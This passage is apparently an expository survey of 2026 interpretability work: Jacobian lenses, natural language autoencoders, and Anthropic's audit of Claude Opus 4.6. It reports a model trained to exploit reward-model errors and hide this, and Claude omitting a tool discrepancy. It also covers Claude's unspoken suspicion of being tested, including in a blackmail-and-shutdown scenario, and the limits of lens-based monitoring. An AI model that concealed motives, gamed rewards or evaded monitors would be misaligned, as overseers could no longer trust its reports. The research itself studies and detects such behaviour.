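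The best answer is that interpretability researchers can run experiments that Spearman and Burt could not. Nobody could raise a pupil's general intelligence and leave everything else alone. Templeton and colleagues turned up one feature out of millions, and Claude began to talk about the Golden Gate Bridge. A statistical artefact would be unlikely to have such a specific effect. The case for neurons is stronger still, because they are parts of the model that exist before anyone analyses it. The researcher adds only the description, which can be shown to be wrong. Tigges and colleagues replaced a neuron with predictions from its description, and if the description had been wrong, the predictions would have repaired little of the damage caused by removing the neuron.

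This reply works better for some labels than for others. The label "Golden Gate Bridge" leads to definite predictions about text and images, and the feature met them. If turning up a "deception" feature produced deceptive text, that would show that the feature is related to deception, but it could still represent fiction, secrecy or the vocabulary of crime. The "John" neuron shows how easily a description can miss what a unit does, even when the unit is real. To justify the label "deception", researchers would have to show that the feature is active when a model misleads someone in ordinary, honest-sounding language and inactive when it summarises a spy novel.

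## Reading unspoken intermediate steps in Claude Sonnet 4.5

Researchers have to name a neuron or an autoencoder feature after they find it, and the name may be wrong. A lens avoids this step because it translates an activation into tokens from the model's vocabulary, ranked by score. In *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models*, Gurnee, Sofroniew and colleagues (2026) built a new lens to look for concepts that a model uses to reach an answer but never writes. They mostly studied Claude Sonnet 4.5, where Anthropic had earlier found emotion vectors.

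One prompt is "The number of legs on the animal that spins webs is", which Claude completes with "8". The word "spider" appears in neither the prompt nor the answer, but the lens shows it at the middle layers. "Spider" could be a step in the model's reasoning or just an association with webs. To find out, the researchers replaced "spider" with "ant" inside the model, and the answer changed to "6".

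### From the logit lens to the Jacobian lens

The new method refines the logit lens, which a writer known as nostalgebraist proposed in 2020. After its last layer, a model rescales the activation h and compares it with the stored list of numbers for each token. If those lists are the rows of a matrix W_U, the probabilities for the next token are

softmax(W_U norm(h))

where norm is the rescaling step and softmax turns scores into probabilities. The logit lens applies the same formula to an activation from an earlier layer, as if the remaining layers did not exist. This works fairly well near the end of the model, because each layer only adds to a running total. It works less well further back, where the model may represent "spider" along a different direction from the one that makes the last layer output the word.

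The Jacobian lens corrects for that difference. Suppose a researcher changes the activation at layer ℓ and position t by a tiny amount. The change passes through the remaining layers and alters the final activation at the same position and at every later one. The Jacobian is the table of numbers that describes this effect. Its entry in row i and column j is the rate at which the i-th number of the final activation changes as the j-th number of the earlier one increases. Gurnee and colleagues averaged these tables over all positions t, all positions t′ from t onwards, and 1,000 prompts similar to the text that models learn from:

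J_ℓ = average of ∂h_final,t′ / ∂h_ℓ,t

The lens multiplies an activation by this average before applying the usual last step:

lens(h_ℓ) = softmax(W_U norm(J_ℓ h_ℓ))

Suppose activations had two numbers, the stored list for "spider" was (0, 1), and the list for "ant" was (1, 0). Suppose the later layers, on average, swap the two numbers. If a middle layer holds (3, 1), the logit lens gives "ant" a score of 3 and "spider" a score of 1. The Jacobian lens first turns (3, 1) into (1, 3), so "spider" scores 3 and "ant" scores 1. If the later layers changed nothing on average, the two lenses would give the same scores.

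The averaging matters because the Jacobian from a single prompt also reflects how the model uses a concept in that prompt. In the question about webs, pushing the activation towards "spider" makes "8" more likely. In a text about Australian wildlife, the same push might make "venomous" more likely. These effects vary from text to text and become faint in the average, while the tendency to say "spider" at some point recurs. The average therefore captures what an activation generally disposes the model to say. Gurnee and colleagues call representations of this kind verbalizable.

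Anthropic also published comments from outside experts, *External commentary on Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Dehaene, Naccache and colleagues, 2026). In them, Neel Nanda explains why the average includes later positions. When a model reads "Michael Jordan", it looks up "basketball" at the word "Jordan", although "basketball" is unlikely to be the next word. A lens that measures effects only on the next word would tend to miss it. In the paper's own comparisons, versions limited in this way did only slightly better than the logit lens. Averaging over ten prompts worked almost as well as averaging over 1,000, and even one prompt gave respectable results, presumably because a single prompt contains many pairs of positions to average over.

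An older method, the tuned lens, also fits a matrix to each layer, but it trains the matrix to predict the model's final output. On the question about webs, it would tend to skip "spider" and show "8", because "8" is the final output. According to Nanda, this happens because the training captures everything the later layers usually compute. A Jacobian measures the effect of a tiny change, which is too small to set off much further computation, so it stays closer to what the activation contains now.

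Apart from the rescaling, a token's score is the dot product of the activation with that token's row of W_U J_ℓ. This row, called the token's lens vector, is a direction that works like a linear probe but needs no labelled examples. Researchers can also use it for steering and ablation.

### The J-space and the swap

Claude's vocabulary has more tokens than an activation has numbers, so some combination of lens vectors could rebuild almost any activation. Gurnee and colleagues therefore define the J-space more narrowly, as the set of activations that can be built from at most k lens vectors with weights that are positive or zero. k is usually no higher than 25.

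Suppose the lens vectors are the three directions from the autoencoder example, (1, 0), (0, 1) and (0.6, 0.8), and k is 1. The activation (3, 4) is in the J-space because it is 5 times the third vector. The activation (4, 3) is outside the J-space, and the nearest point in the J-space is (2.88, 3.84). That point is the activation's J-space part, and the remainder is (1.12, −0.84). Any activation can be split this way.

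In Claude Sonnet 4.5, lens readings from about the first third of the layers are mostly noise, and readings from the last few layers show the token the model is about to write. The concepts of interest appear in the layers in between, from about 38% to 92% of the way through the model. At a typical position in these layers, about 25 lens vectors are active at above-chance levels. Together they never account for more than 10% of the variation in the activations, so the lens misses most of what the model represents.

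To test whether a concept matters, the researchers exchange it for another one. Let V be the matrix whose two columns are the lens vectors for "spider" and "ant". They compute how much of each vector the activation contains, c = V⁺h, where V⁺ is the pseudoinverse, a generalised inverse that allows for vectors not at right angles. They then swap the two amounts to get c′ and set

h_new = h + V(c′ − c)

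If the spider vector is (1, 0, 0), the ant vector is (0, 1, 0), and the activation is (3, 0.5, 2), the new activation is (0.5, 3, 2). Everything outside the plane of the two vectors stays the same.

### Silent arithmetic and two-step questions

In one experiment, the researchers asked Claude to copy the sentence "The old painting hung crookedly on the wall" while working out 3² − 2 in its head. Claude wrote none of the arithmetic, but when the researchers applied the lens in the middle of the word "crookedly", the top tokens changed over successive layers from "arithmetic" and "math" to "nine" and then "seven". In the last few layers, they switched to "edly", the rest of the word Claude was copying.

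When the researchers did not tell Claude to do the task, the target concept almost never appeared in the lens. The concept appeared less often when they told Claude to ignore it than when they told Claude to concentrate on it, but more often than when they did not mention it. Telling Claude to ignore a concept therefore seems to activate it slightly, so the appearance of "bomb" in a lens reading is not enough to conclude that the model is planning anything with bombs.

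Longer calculations gave a clearer sequence. For (4 + 17) × 2 + 7, Claude Opus 4.5 answered 49. In the lens, 21 reached the top rank first, 42 followed after about 8% of the model's depth, and 49 came last. Nanda found this persuasive because the researchers also found the three numbers at the same depths using differences of mean activations, which do not depend on the lens.

The main evidence comes from swaps, because the order in which numbers appear does not show that the model uses them. Gurnee and colleagues wrote 50 questions that require an unstated intermediate fact, like the one about webs, and swapped that fact for another of the same type. The answer that fitted the new fact became the model's first choice in 54% of trials on Claude Haiku 4.5 and 70% on both Sonnet 4.5 and Opus 4.5.

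The swaps also affected planning. Given the line "The soldier marched into the night", Claude finished the couplet with "the coming fight". The lens showed "fight" at the start of the second line, before Claude had written any of it. After the researchers swapped "fight" for "light", the couplet ended in "morning light". The change from "coming" to "morning" shows that the planned rhyme influenced a word that came before it.

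If "France" is a general-purpose representation, one swap should change the answers to many questions. After the researchers replaced it with "China", Claude gave China's capital, language and continent when asked about France's. Across 16 kinds of question about countries, months, animals and numbers, such swaps produced the intended answer in 76 of 192 trials, and in 101 when the researchers doubled the swap's strength. Most failures came where the original concept was only weakly present in the lens. Countries worked best and number words worst, perhaps because Claude computes with small numbers outside the J-space, or because its representation of "four" does not line up with the lens vector for that token.

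### From Spanish to French

Gurnee and colleagues also looked for tasks that a swap does not affect. They gave Claude passages in Spanish that never named the language, followed by a question or an instruction. They swapped "Spanish" for "French" across the tokens of the question.

When asked what language the passage was in, Claude now answered "French". Its answer for a famous author in that language changed from Gabriel García Márquez to Victor Hugo, and its answer for the currency before the euro changed from the peseta to the franc. But when asked to continue the passage, it still wrote fluent Spanish, and it still detected a French sentence that the researchers had inserted into the Spanish text. The results were similar across eight passages. "Spanish" appeared in the lens about equally often in all the tasks.

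So Claude has information about the passage's language in more than one form, and the lens vector for "Spanish" affects only some of the tasks that use this information. The researchers left the passage unchanged, so Claude could still get the language from it when it continued writing. But the passage was also unchanged when Claude answered "French", so the tasks seem to depend on different representations.

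A second experiment used line length, which was sometimes missing from the lens. Claude can continue a text with a fixed line width and break each line at about the right column, so it must keep track of the length in some form, but no numbers appeared in the lens while it did this. When the researchers asked for the length of a line, numbers appeared and Claude answered "46". Swapping every number in the forties for one in the sixties changed the answer to "65" but had no effect on where Claude broke its lines. When they asked only for the first letter of the number, the same swap changed the answer from "F" to "S".

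This limits what a monitor can conclude when a concept is absent from a lens reading. Gurnee and colleagues call line-breaking automatic, comparing it to things people do without thinking, and warn that a harmful habit might become automatic too after enough training. They have no rule for predicting which tasks will involve the J-space.

### How much of a concept the lens captures

A successful swap shows that a lens vector can affect an answer, but other directions for the same concept might work as well. To compare them, Gurnee and colleagues built concept vectors without the lens. For each concept, they recorded the activation just before Claude replied to "Tell me about [concept]", then subtracted the average for 100 other concepts. They split each vector into a J-space part, made from 16 lens vectors, and the remainder. The J-space part accounted for a median of only 6–7% of the vector's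 variance.

They then asked Claude to think of something, such as a sport, and name it. Without intervention, it chose soccer. They tried to change this to another sport using each part of the concept vector separately, with both parts scaled to the same size. A trial succeeded if the new sport was among the model's top five outputs. They ran a similar test on 90 two-step questions, representing each unstated fact by a difference of means. In this test, the J-space part held about 10–15% of the variance. A trial succeeded only if the model's top output was the answer that fitted the new fact.

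| What the researchers swapped | Naming a chosen item | Two-step questions |
|---|---|---|
| Lens vectors | 88% | 60% |
| J-space part of the concept vector | 59% | 61% |
| Remainder | 5% | 28% |
| Remainder, with the concept's J-space content held fixed | 0% | 6% |

In the trials for the last row, the researchers kept the relevant lens vectors at their original levels throughout the model. The remainder then had almost no effect, so most of its earlier effect came from later layers moving the concept back into the J-space.

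The result for naming is partly built into the method, since the researchers chose lens vectors for their effect on what the model says. The two-step questions are better evidence, because the definition doesn't require unspoken facts to work through the same vectors. Both comparisons also scaled the two parts to equal length. The J-space part has 6.5% of a vector's variance and so only about a quarter of its length, which means the scaling made it nearly four times as strong, relative to the remainder, as it normally is. The test therefore shows which part has more effect for its size.

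Removing lens vectors avoids the scaling problem. At each position, the researchers removed the ten most active lens vectors across a range of layers, except those for tokens Claude was about to write. When they did this across the widest range of layers, accuracy on two-step questions fell almost to zero. Scores for judging sentiment and answering multiple-choice questions barely changed, while scores for translation, analogies and summaries fell well below those of the smaller Claude Haiku 4.5. Performance on school mathematics problems fell much less when Claude could write out its steps. Some of this pattern may reflect difficulty, since any damage to a model is likely to impair writing a sonnet more than answering a multiple-choice question. But the smaller drop when Claude could write out its steps is what one would expect if the J-space normally holds the intermediate results.

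Viswanath repeated the split on a 70-billion-parameter Llama model, using a test in which the model reports concepts that a researcher has added to its activations. The model reported the J-space part but not the remainder. Its reports became gradually more frequent as Viswanath allowed more directions into the J-space part, so the boundary between what the model can and cannot report seems to depend partly on how many directions the researcher includes.

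### Neel Nanda's assessment and replication

Nanda, who works for a competitor of Anthropic, already suspected that models have a kind of working memory for intermediate results, and the paper convinced him. He considers the J-space a useful approximation of that memory but does not accept every detail in the paper's description of its structure.

He and two junior researchers, Camila Blank and Agam Bhatia, built a Jacobian lens for the open model Qwen 3.6 27B. They used 25 prompts of 128 tokens each. A coding agent working from the paper did much of the job well. Swapping the item that Qwen was about to name had a weak effect in the expected direction. Telling Qwen to concentrate on a concept worked moderately well, and the layers fell into bands as they had in Claude, though less cleanly. The multilingual results replicated for both reading and swapping, as did a test with typing errors.

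The poetry and arithmetic results did not replicate in Qwen. Nanda thinks this could be due to mistakes in the experiment or to Qwen being a weaker model. These were two of the Claude results that had most impressed him, so they would be worth trying again on a stronger open model. Researchers outside Anthropic cannot repeat the original experiments because they have no access to Claude's activations.

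Two-step questions gave an ambiguous result. Swapping the unstated fact changed Qwen's answers, but swapping the answer itself always worked better. The trouble is that the lists of numbers for related words may differ by a fixed step, as those for "king" and "queen" do. Suppose that

γ(Paris) ≈ γ(France) + γ_capital

γ(Beijing) ≈ γ(China) + γ_capital

where γ is the stored list for a word and γ_capital is a shared direction. Subtracting the first line from the second gives

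γ(Beijing) − γ(Paris) ≈ γ(China) − γ(France)

Replacing "France" with "China" would then push the output from "Paris" to "Beijing" directly, even if the model never used the country to look up its capital.

Gurnee and colleagues had considered a similar objection, that swapping the unstated fact might change the answer directly. If it did, the swap should take effect at the same depth as a swap of the answer. In Claude Sonnet 4.5, it took effect about 17% earlier, which suggests that the model used the fact before it had the answer. Nanda accepts this for Claude. He suspects that the questions simple enough for Qwen included too many pairs like France and Paris, so his result neither confirms nor refutes the claim for Qwen.

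*J-Lens*, a forum post about a replication on GPT-2, reports a clearer failure. The Jacobian lens ranked the correct answer lower than the logit lens did at all 11 layers, even after the post's author refitted it on 150 passages instead of 30. GPT-2 dates from 2019 and is tiny by current standards. Gurnee and colleagues do not know how large a model must be to have a J-space, so the failure may be due more to GPT-2 than to the lens.

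For practical work, Nanda trusts the lens more for suggesting explanations than for confirming them. His best example is a test in which Claude Opus 4.5 searched the web and received fake results reporting that Anthropic had closed its interpretability team. Claude ignored them and reported made-up progress in interpretability instead. When Nanda's example applies the lens to the search results, it shows "fake", "injection" and "fraud", which suggests that Claude took the results for a prompt injection, an attempt to manipulate a model through text that it reads. Nanda says he would not have thought of that explanation.

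Confirming such an explanation is harder, because lens vectors are noisy estimates of the model's real directions. The noise only adds some irrelevant words when a researcher reads the top tokens, but when a researcher removes a concept, part of it stays behind, and a stronger intervention to remove the rest also increases the error. If the model then writes a long reply, the intervention may mainly change its choice of words, as with steering along emotion directions. Nanda raises this objection to an experiment on evaluation awareness. He also wants to know how often the lens shows a concept that plays no part in the computation, which nobody has measured well.

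### The comparison with a global workspace

The paper's title refers to global workspace theory, a theory of human consciousness. According to the theory, the brain does most of its work in specialised systems that operate without awareness, and a person becomes conscious of something when it enters a shared workspace that many of these systems can read. Gurnee and colleagues see a parallel in the J-space because the model can report its contents, use them for many tasks, and hold only a few at a time. They take no position on whether Claude has experiences.

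Stanislas Dehaene and Lionel Naccache, neuroscientists who helped develop the theory, welcome the comparison but have reservations. In the brain, information enters the workspace suddenly and completely, which is called ignition. Dehaene and Naccache argue that the paper has not fully demonstrated this in Claude, although a later experiment provided some evidence for it. The researchers fed Claude a blend of two country names. In early layers, the activation varied smoothly with the proportions of the blend. From about 38% of the way through the layers, it matched one country or the other.

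They also note that 25 active concepts is well above the three or four items usually estimated for human working memory, though many of the 25 are near-synonyms. When Claude read lists of unrelated words, only about six appeared in the lens at once, and only one or two at any single layer. Other differences from humans are harder to dismiss. A transformer lacks the loops that sustain activity in the brain, and Claude has neither a body nor lasting memories of its conversations.

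In the same commentary, Patrick Butlin and colleagues at Eleos AI, which studies whether AI systems could be conscious, argue that the evidence shows many representations share some special properties, but does not yet show that they belong to one connected system. They add that lens vectors might have wide effects inside the model simply because the method selects directions with large effects on the output.

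### Concepts longer than one token

A Jacobian lens can only show single tokens, so "prompt injection" appears as "prompt" and "injection", if at all, and the reader has to connect them. The lens also doesn't show how concepts relate to each other, so a reading with "dog", "man" and "bite" does not reveal who bit whom.

Nanda's team found evidence that what the lens can show depends heavily on the model's vocabulary. Qwen has many Chinese tokens, some of which express a whole phrase. On ambiguous text, such as puns and crossword clues, the lens showed tokens meaning "what does this mean?" and "this sentence". When the team steered against these tokens, Qwen recognised puns less often. The model seems to represent the need to interpret a sentence, which a lens limited to English tokens could not have shown with a single word.

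Gong, Huang and Wang (2026), in *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs*, try to recover whole phrases with a method called Concept Lens. In one example, they prompt Llama-3.1-8B for the name of the boundary around an object whose gravity traps light. The answer is "event horizon", and the unstated step is "black hole". An ordinary Jacobian lens ranks "black" eighth.

The method takes high-ranking tokens such as "black" and has the model complete each one, given the original prompt, to produce candidate phrases such as "black hole". It then places each candidate in a fixed text containing an instruction to remember the phrase, followed by a neutral fact about Paris. The activations over that fact, minus their usual average, serve as the direction for the phrase. The method converts this direction to the layer under study and scores the phrase by how closely the direction matches the original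 activation.

Gong and colleagues tested this on 2,400 prompts in each of five models. The right phrase reached the top ten at some layer for 36.6% of prompts on average, compared with 21.7% for Template Lens, an earlier method that chooses from a fixed list of phrases. Most failures came from the first step, which left the right phrase out of the candidates. When the researchers added it, it reached the top ten for at least 80% of prompts in every model.

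The first step uses the prompt, so it could produce a phrase that fits the text but that the model never represented. The second step guards against this by comparing the phrase with the activation. In one pair of logic puzzles, Llama answered "Noor is the youngest" to both, although the statements in one puzzle contradicted each other. Concept Lens showed "contradiction between the statements" for that puzzle and "youngest person" for the other. Swapping phrases also shifted the models' answers in the expected direction, which supports the claim that the directions represent something the models use.

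### Reducing the noise

Other work tries to improve the average Jacobian. *R-Lens* (2026) changes how errors travel backwards through the layers when a researcher computes the Jacobian. This gives clearer readings in the early layers and fewer irrelevant tokens. When Gong and colleagues used it in place of the Jacobian lens, their success rate rose from 36.6% to 54.5%.

Ayonrinde and Lindsey (2026), in *Circuits Updates*, found that some positions in a text contribute very noisy Jacobians, which spoil an average that counts every position equally. Their J++ lens sorts the activations at each layer into clusters, computes a separate Jacobian for each cluster, and combines the Jacobians with learned weights, which mostly discard the bad clusters. It also includes the R-lens correction and filters out tokens that keep appearing for no good reason. The result is still one matrix per layer, so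 researchers can use it wherever they used the original. In Ayonrinde and Lindsey's tests, it found intermediate steps more reliably than either earlier lens.

These tests measure how often a lens finds a concept that the researchers expect. A lens could do well on them and still show many concepts that play no part in the computation. To measure how often that happens, researchers would need cases in which they know the model has not used a plausible concept. Such cases are much harder to construct.

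### A move that a probe can read and the lens cannot

Dimofte, Bau and colleagues (2026), in *Model Internals Speak Volumes*, compared the lens with ordinary probes on a task where both could be scored. Two open models, GPT-OSS-20B and Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, had to move through a small maze towards a goal, reasoning in writing before each move. The researchers cut off a model's reasoning at a given point and made the model answer up, down, left or right to learn which move it favoured there.

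They then used the lens in two ways. The first was to pick the move whose token the lens ranked highest. The second was to measure what they call loudness, the logarithm of the total probability that the lens gives to a set V of related words:

loudness = log Σ lens(h)_v, summed over every word v in V

For movement, V contained several hundred tokens, including "left", "vertical", arrows and words in other languages. If the lens gives these tokens a combined probability of 0.2 at one position and 0.01 at another, movement is louder at the first position, whichever direction the tokens indicate.

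The lens identified the move only slightly better than chance, with a balanced accuracy of 0.266 for GPT-OSS and 0.332 for Qwen, where chance is 0.25. At the same layers and on the loudest positions, linear probes scored 0.800 and 0.507, and small neural networks scored 0.857 and 0.626. The activations clearly contained information about the move that the lens did not show.

Loudness was more useful. Probes read the move better at loud positions than at random ones in every layer, even after the researchers excluded positions near a direction word the model had written. The loudness of words about the maze's layout did not predict how well the probes read the move. The lens could therefore show where a model was dealing with directions, but only a probe trained on labelled examples could read which direction it favoured.

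There are several possible reasons the lens failed to identify the move. The model may handle the choice outside the J-space, as Claude does with line lengths. The tokens for the four moves may also poorly match how the model represents them, which is one of the explanations Gurnee and colleagues offer for number words. Or the lens may have been a poor fit. Dimofte and colleagues computed its Jacobians from maze problems instead of varied text, so their average may have kept some links that hold only in mazes. Refitting the lens on ordinary text would test this last explanation.

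## Describing activations in sentences: the audit of Claude Opus 4.6

A sentence can show how concepts relate to each other, which a list of tokens from the Jacobian lens does not. In *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*, Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) trained copies of Claude to describe Claude's activations in sentences. Anthropic used the method in its pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, mainly to look for suspicions that the model had not put into words. *Can Large Language Models Explain Their Internal Mechanisms?* (Hussein, Ghandeharioun and colleagues, 2024) describes Patchscopes, an earlier way of having a model decode its own activations. A researcher copies an activation into a second prompt, written to elicit a description, and the model completes it.

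### From activation to text and back

A natural language autoencoder needs three copies of the same model. The first, the target, stays fixed while researchers record its activations at one layer, usually about two-thirds of the way through the model.

The second copy, the verbalizer, gets a prompt asking it to describe an activation. One token in the prompt is a placeholder, and the researchers replace its list of numbers with the activation. The verbalizer then writes four or five short passages. The third copy, the reconstructor, keeps only the layers up to the one under study. It receives the passages but not the activation or the original text. A learned linear map then turns the reconstructor's activation at the last token into a guess at the original activation.

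If h is the original activation, z is the description and AR(z) is the reconstructor's guess, training minimises the average of

‖h − AR(z)‖²

A sparse autoencoder minimises the same kind of error, but it encodes the activation as a list of feature strengths instead of a few paragraphs of English.

Fraser-Taliente and colleagues report the result as the fraction of variance explained, which is 1 minus the average squared error divided by the activations' average squared distance from their mean. Suppose the only activations are (1, 0) and (0, 1). Their mean is (0.5, 0.5), and each has a squared distance of 0.5 from it. If the reconstructor guesses (0.7, 0.3) for the first and (0.3, 0.7) for the second, each squared error is 0.18 and the score is 1 − 0.18/0.5 = 0.64. The autoencoders for Claude reached 0.6 to 0.8.

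Training has two stages because a fresh copy of Claude has never processed a middle-layer activation in place of a token and writes nonsense when given one. In the first stage, Claude Opus 4.5 read passages and wrote down what a language model would be "thinking about" at the end of each. The verbalizer learned to produce these summaries from the activations, and the reconstructor learned to reconstruct the activations from the summaries. This brought the score to between 0.3 and 0.4.

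The second stage is reinforcement learning. The verbalizer's reward is higher the closer the reconstruction is to the original, and the reconstructor continues to train on the verbalizer's output. A further penalty applies when the verbalizer drifts from its earlier style. The reconstruction error does not measure whether the text is true or even readable. In some early runs without the first stage, the text degenerated into gibberish while the score went up.

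### Whether the descriptions became more informative

The researchers built five tests in which they knew what an activation ought to contain, such as a user's occupation revealed by the context. They ran the tests on Claude Haiku 3.5, Haiku 4.5 and Opus 4.6 at several points during training, and scores improved for all three. Some gains were small. On a classification test, the descriptions for Opus 4.6 went from 83% to 86%, so most of that ability was already there after the first stage. A model that could read the original text would probably do well on all five tests, so the tests compare one set of descriptions with another but do not show that the method beats reading the transcript.

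Better reconstruction does not guarantee a more useful description. In *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders*, Bazzani and Mossing (2026) trained several of these autoencoders for the open model Qwen3-8B. Scores on all their tests improved over the first 100 rounds of reinforcement learning. After that, reconstruction kept improving, but the descriptions became worse at mentioning how the model had solved a mathematics problem and at revealing when a book was written. They suggest that the verbalizer dropped these facts to make room for others that did more to reduce reconstruction error.

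Their study also offers evidence that descriptions can reveal something a model does not report. They asked Qwen to judge a blogger's age group, the period of a book, and the native language of someone who had written an essay in English. They worded each question in 32 ways, and for almost every wording, Qwen was more accurate when it read descriptions of four to eight of its own activations than when it read the text itself. Claude Opus 4.8 did much better than Qwen from the text alone, so a more capable model could get the information without the descriptions. But someone who had only Qwen could learn more from the descriptions than from asking it about the text.

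### What the audit of Opus 4.6 found

An early version of Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in another language. In one case it replied in Russian, and the descriptions of its activations referred to Russian long before the reply began, even before the user's message mentioned vodka. Changing "vodka" to "champagne" made no difference. In five transcripts, each with a different language, the descriptions repeatedly referred to the language the model later used and hardly ever to any other.

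The researchers guessed that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with a reply left in the original language, and they later found such examples in the training data. This is the best confirmation in the study because it came from outside the model and did not depend on any method of reading activations.

In a second case, Claude had to use a tool for a sum whose answer was 491, but the researchers had rigged the tool to return 492. Claude reported 491 without mentioning the discrepancy. The descriptions suggested that it had worked out 491 before calling the tool and then relied on that earlier answer. They also referred to deception, but only at the token where Claude gave its answer, so the researchers concluded that Claude had registered the mismatch without planning to deceive. To check whether Claude had relied on its earlier answer, they traced which autoencoder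 features had affected the answer it reported. A feature for numbers ending in 91 was active while Claude read the question, and it influenced the reported answer more than the tool's result did.

The reconstructor also makes it possible to test a description by editing it. After the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", Opus 4.6 plans to end the couplet with "rabbit", and the description at the line break mentions rabbits. The researchers changed the rabbits to mice and the carrots to cheese, ran both versions through the reconstructor, and took the difference:

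Δ = AR(edited text) − AR(original text)

They then added a multiple of Δ to Claude's activation at the line break. About half the time, Claude ended the couplet with "mouse" or "house". Since the edited description contained those words, the edit may simply have made them more likely.

Another experiment avoids this problem. The system prompt contained a formula that rewarded even numbers, and the user asked for a random odd number. Claude nearly always gave an even number and never mentioned the reward, although the reward appeared in the descriptions of its activations. The researchers edited the descriptions so that even numbers brought a penalty. Adding the resulting Δ at a single token increased odd answers more than adding a random direction did. A general push towards the word "penalty" would not explain a switch to odd numbers. However, the setting is fragile, because Claude's preference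 for even numbers depended on the size of the reward and the researchers could not reproduce it through the public version of the model.

### Suspicions of being tested that Claude did not express

Safety tests are informative only if a model behaves in them as it would in real use. Opus 4.6 so often expressed suspicion that it was being tested that Apollo Research, an outside group that tests models for deception, did not expect to learn much about the model's alignment without substantial further work. According to *Where we are on evaluation awareness*, METR, another evaluator, said this was its main concern about Anthropic's assessment. Researchers can count the suspicions a model writes down, but it might also have suspicions it doesn't write down.

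In one of Anthropic's tests, Claude learns that an engineer called Kyle plans to shut it down and is having an affair, which Claude could use to blackmail him. In one transcript, Claude declined to blackmail Kyle and wrote nothing about a test, but a description of its activations read, "this feels like a constructed scenario designed to manipulate me".

To measure how common this was, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues picked 50 random tokens from each of Claude's responses and had a grader model read the description for each one. They counted a transcript as showing awareness if the grader flagged at least one of the 50 descriptions. Two of the researchers graded 186 descriptions by hand and agreed with the grader on 97% of them.

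By this measure, awareness exceeded 5% on 10 of 16 evaluations, and Claude never mentioned a test in 7 of those 10. According to Anthropic's *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), the figure was 16% on a test of destructive actions during coding and 26% on SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming problems. It was under 1% for conversations with real users who had agreed to let Anthropic train on their data.

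That last figure matters because flagging a transcript when any one of 50 descriptions mentions a test could easily produce false alarms. If each description wrongly mentioned a test 1% of the time, independently of the others, about 40% of ordinary transcripts would be flagged. Flagging fewer than 1% of ordinary transcripts implies fewer than one false mention in about 5,000 descriptions.

Nobody can observe what Claude believed, so the researchers had no correct answers to check these measurements against. They tested the measure by changing things that ought to affect Claude's suspicion. When they steered Claude towards or away from evaluation awareness, the measure rose or fell accordingly on all six evaluations they tried. They also rewrote the prompts of eleven evaluations to make them more realistic. For instance, they turned an exam question about a chemical into a message from someone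 who had just made it in a laboratory. Measured awareness fell or stayed the same on all eleven, though several of the differences were small enough to be due to chance.

These results show that the descriptions track something connected with being tested, which need not be a belief that a test is taking place. One excerpt that the grader counted as aware described the text only as consistent with the format of SWE-bench. A model can recognise a familiar kind of programming problem without concluding that anyone is testing it. The rewritten prompts do not separate recognition from belief, because making a prompt more realistic also removes the familiar format. The blackmail excerpt is better evidence of suspicion, since it describes the situation as an attempt at manipulation.

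The measure also misses cases. On the blackmail test, Claude wrote down its suspicion more often than it appeared in the descriptions, and even descriptions of tokens right next to a written suspicion could omit it. The researchers therefore use the percentages to compare evaluations with each other, not to estimate how often Claude believed it was in a test, and this applies to the 26% figure too.

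### An audit of a deliberately misaligned model

Anthropic had earlier trained a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 to have a hidden motive, so the researchers already knew what there was to find. They first trained it on documents about an invented Oxford study listing 52 errors in reward models, the systems that score a model's answers during training. One supposed error was a preference for recipes containing chocolate. They then trained the model to exploit 47 of these errors and to hide this.

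An auditing agent built on Claude Sonnet 4.6 had to discover why the model behaved oddly. To succeed, it had to establish that the model knew its habits exploited errors in reward models. Anthropic reports that agents with a natural language autoencoder succeeded in 12–15% of audits without access to the training data. Agents without one succeeded in less than 3%, even with other interpretability tools. In a typical success, the agent got the model to add chocolate to a recipe and found descriptions of this as a known bias of reward models. Sparse autoencoders revealed a feature for chocolate in recipes but none for the idea that connected all the habits.

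Most audits still failed, even at a success rate of 12–15%. Agents that could search the documents from the first stage of training often found the invented study almost immediately, and the descriptions gave them no added advantage. The choice of layer also mattered a lot. When the researchers trained an autoencoder at a later layer, its descriptions mentioned particular habits but not reward models.

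The verbalizer began as a copy of the misaligned model, so it had also learned the contents of the invented study. When it received an activation from a recipe with chocolate in it, it might have drawn the explanation from that training rather than from the activation. The explanation would still help an auditor find out what the model has learned, but it would not show that the model was representing reward models as it wrote the recipe. Giving the same verbalizer activations from the original Haiku 3.5, which was not trained on the study, would help to identify the source. If the descriptions still mentioned reward models, they would be coming from the verbalizer.

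In *Verbalizing Activation Differences with Natural Language Autoencoders*, Blasi Núñez, Barmina and colleagues (2026) studied models that had each learned to conceal a secret word. They subtracted the original model's activations from those of each altered model and had a verbalizer describe the difference. This recovered the secret word, a much simpler secret than a motive, for most of the models. Further training on such differences improved the results even for models left out of that training, so memorised words are unlikely to explain the results for those models.

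### Invented details and how to catch them

Many statements in the descriptions are false. One description of the carrot couplet quoted a line about "wearing my white jacket" that appears nowhere in the text. A description of a passage about a historical dynasty may name a king whom the passage never mentions. The rate of false claims about the text stayed roughly flat during training, although reconstruction improved.

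Šekrst and Geld (2026), in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining*, argue that the training objective allows this because a sentence can identify an activation while describing it wrongly. Suppose the verbalizer wrote "calm" whenever an activation represented anger and "angry" whenever one represented calm. If the reconstructor had learned the same swap, the reconstruction error would be just as low as with correct descriptions.

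Fraser-Taliente and colleagues looked for private codes by paraphrasing the descriptions, shuffling their passages or translating them into French before passing them to the reconstructor. The score fell only slightly, so the information depended little on exact wording or order. This test would not catch the swap between "calm" and "angry", because the swap would survive translation into French. But a swap that large is unlikely, because both parts first learned from summaries that used words with their ordinary meanings.

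Smaller distortions are more plausible. The name of a king could become shorthand for "a text about this dynasty" without making the reconstruction worse. The researchers found some sign of this when they deleted claims one at a time and measured how much worse the reconstruction became. Deleting true claims hurt it most, but deleting false claims related to the text hurt it more than deleting unrelated false ones, so some of the false details were probably helping. The results varied too much between texts for this test to confirm or reject any single claim.

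Other checks are more useful in practice. Claims about the general subject of a text were true more often than claims about names or quotations. Claims that recurred in the descriptions of several nearby tokens were more reliable than those that appeared once. A reader can also check any claim about the text itself against the text.

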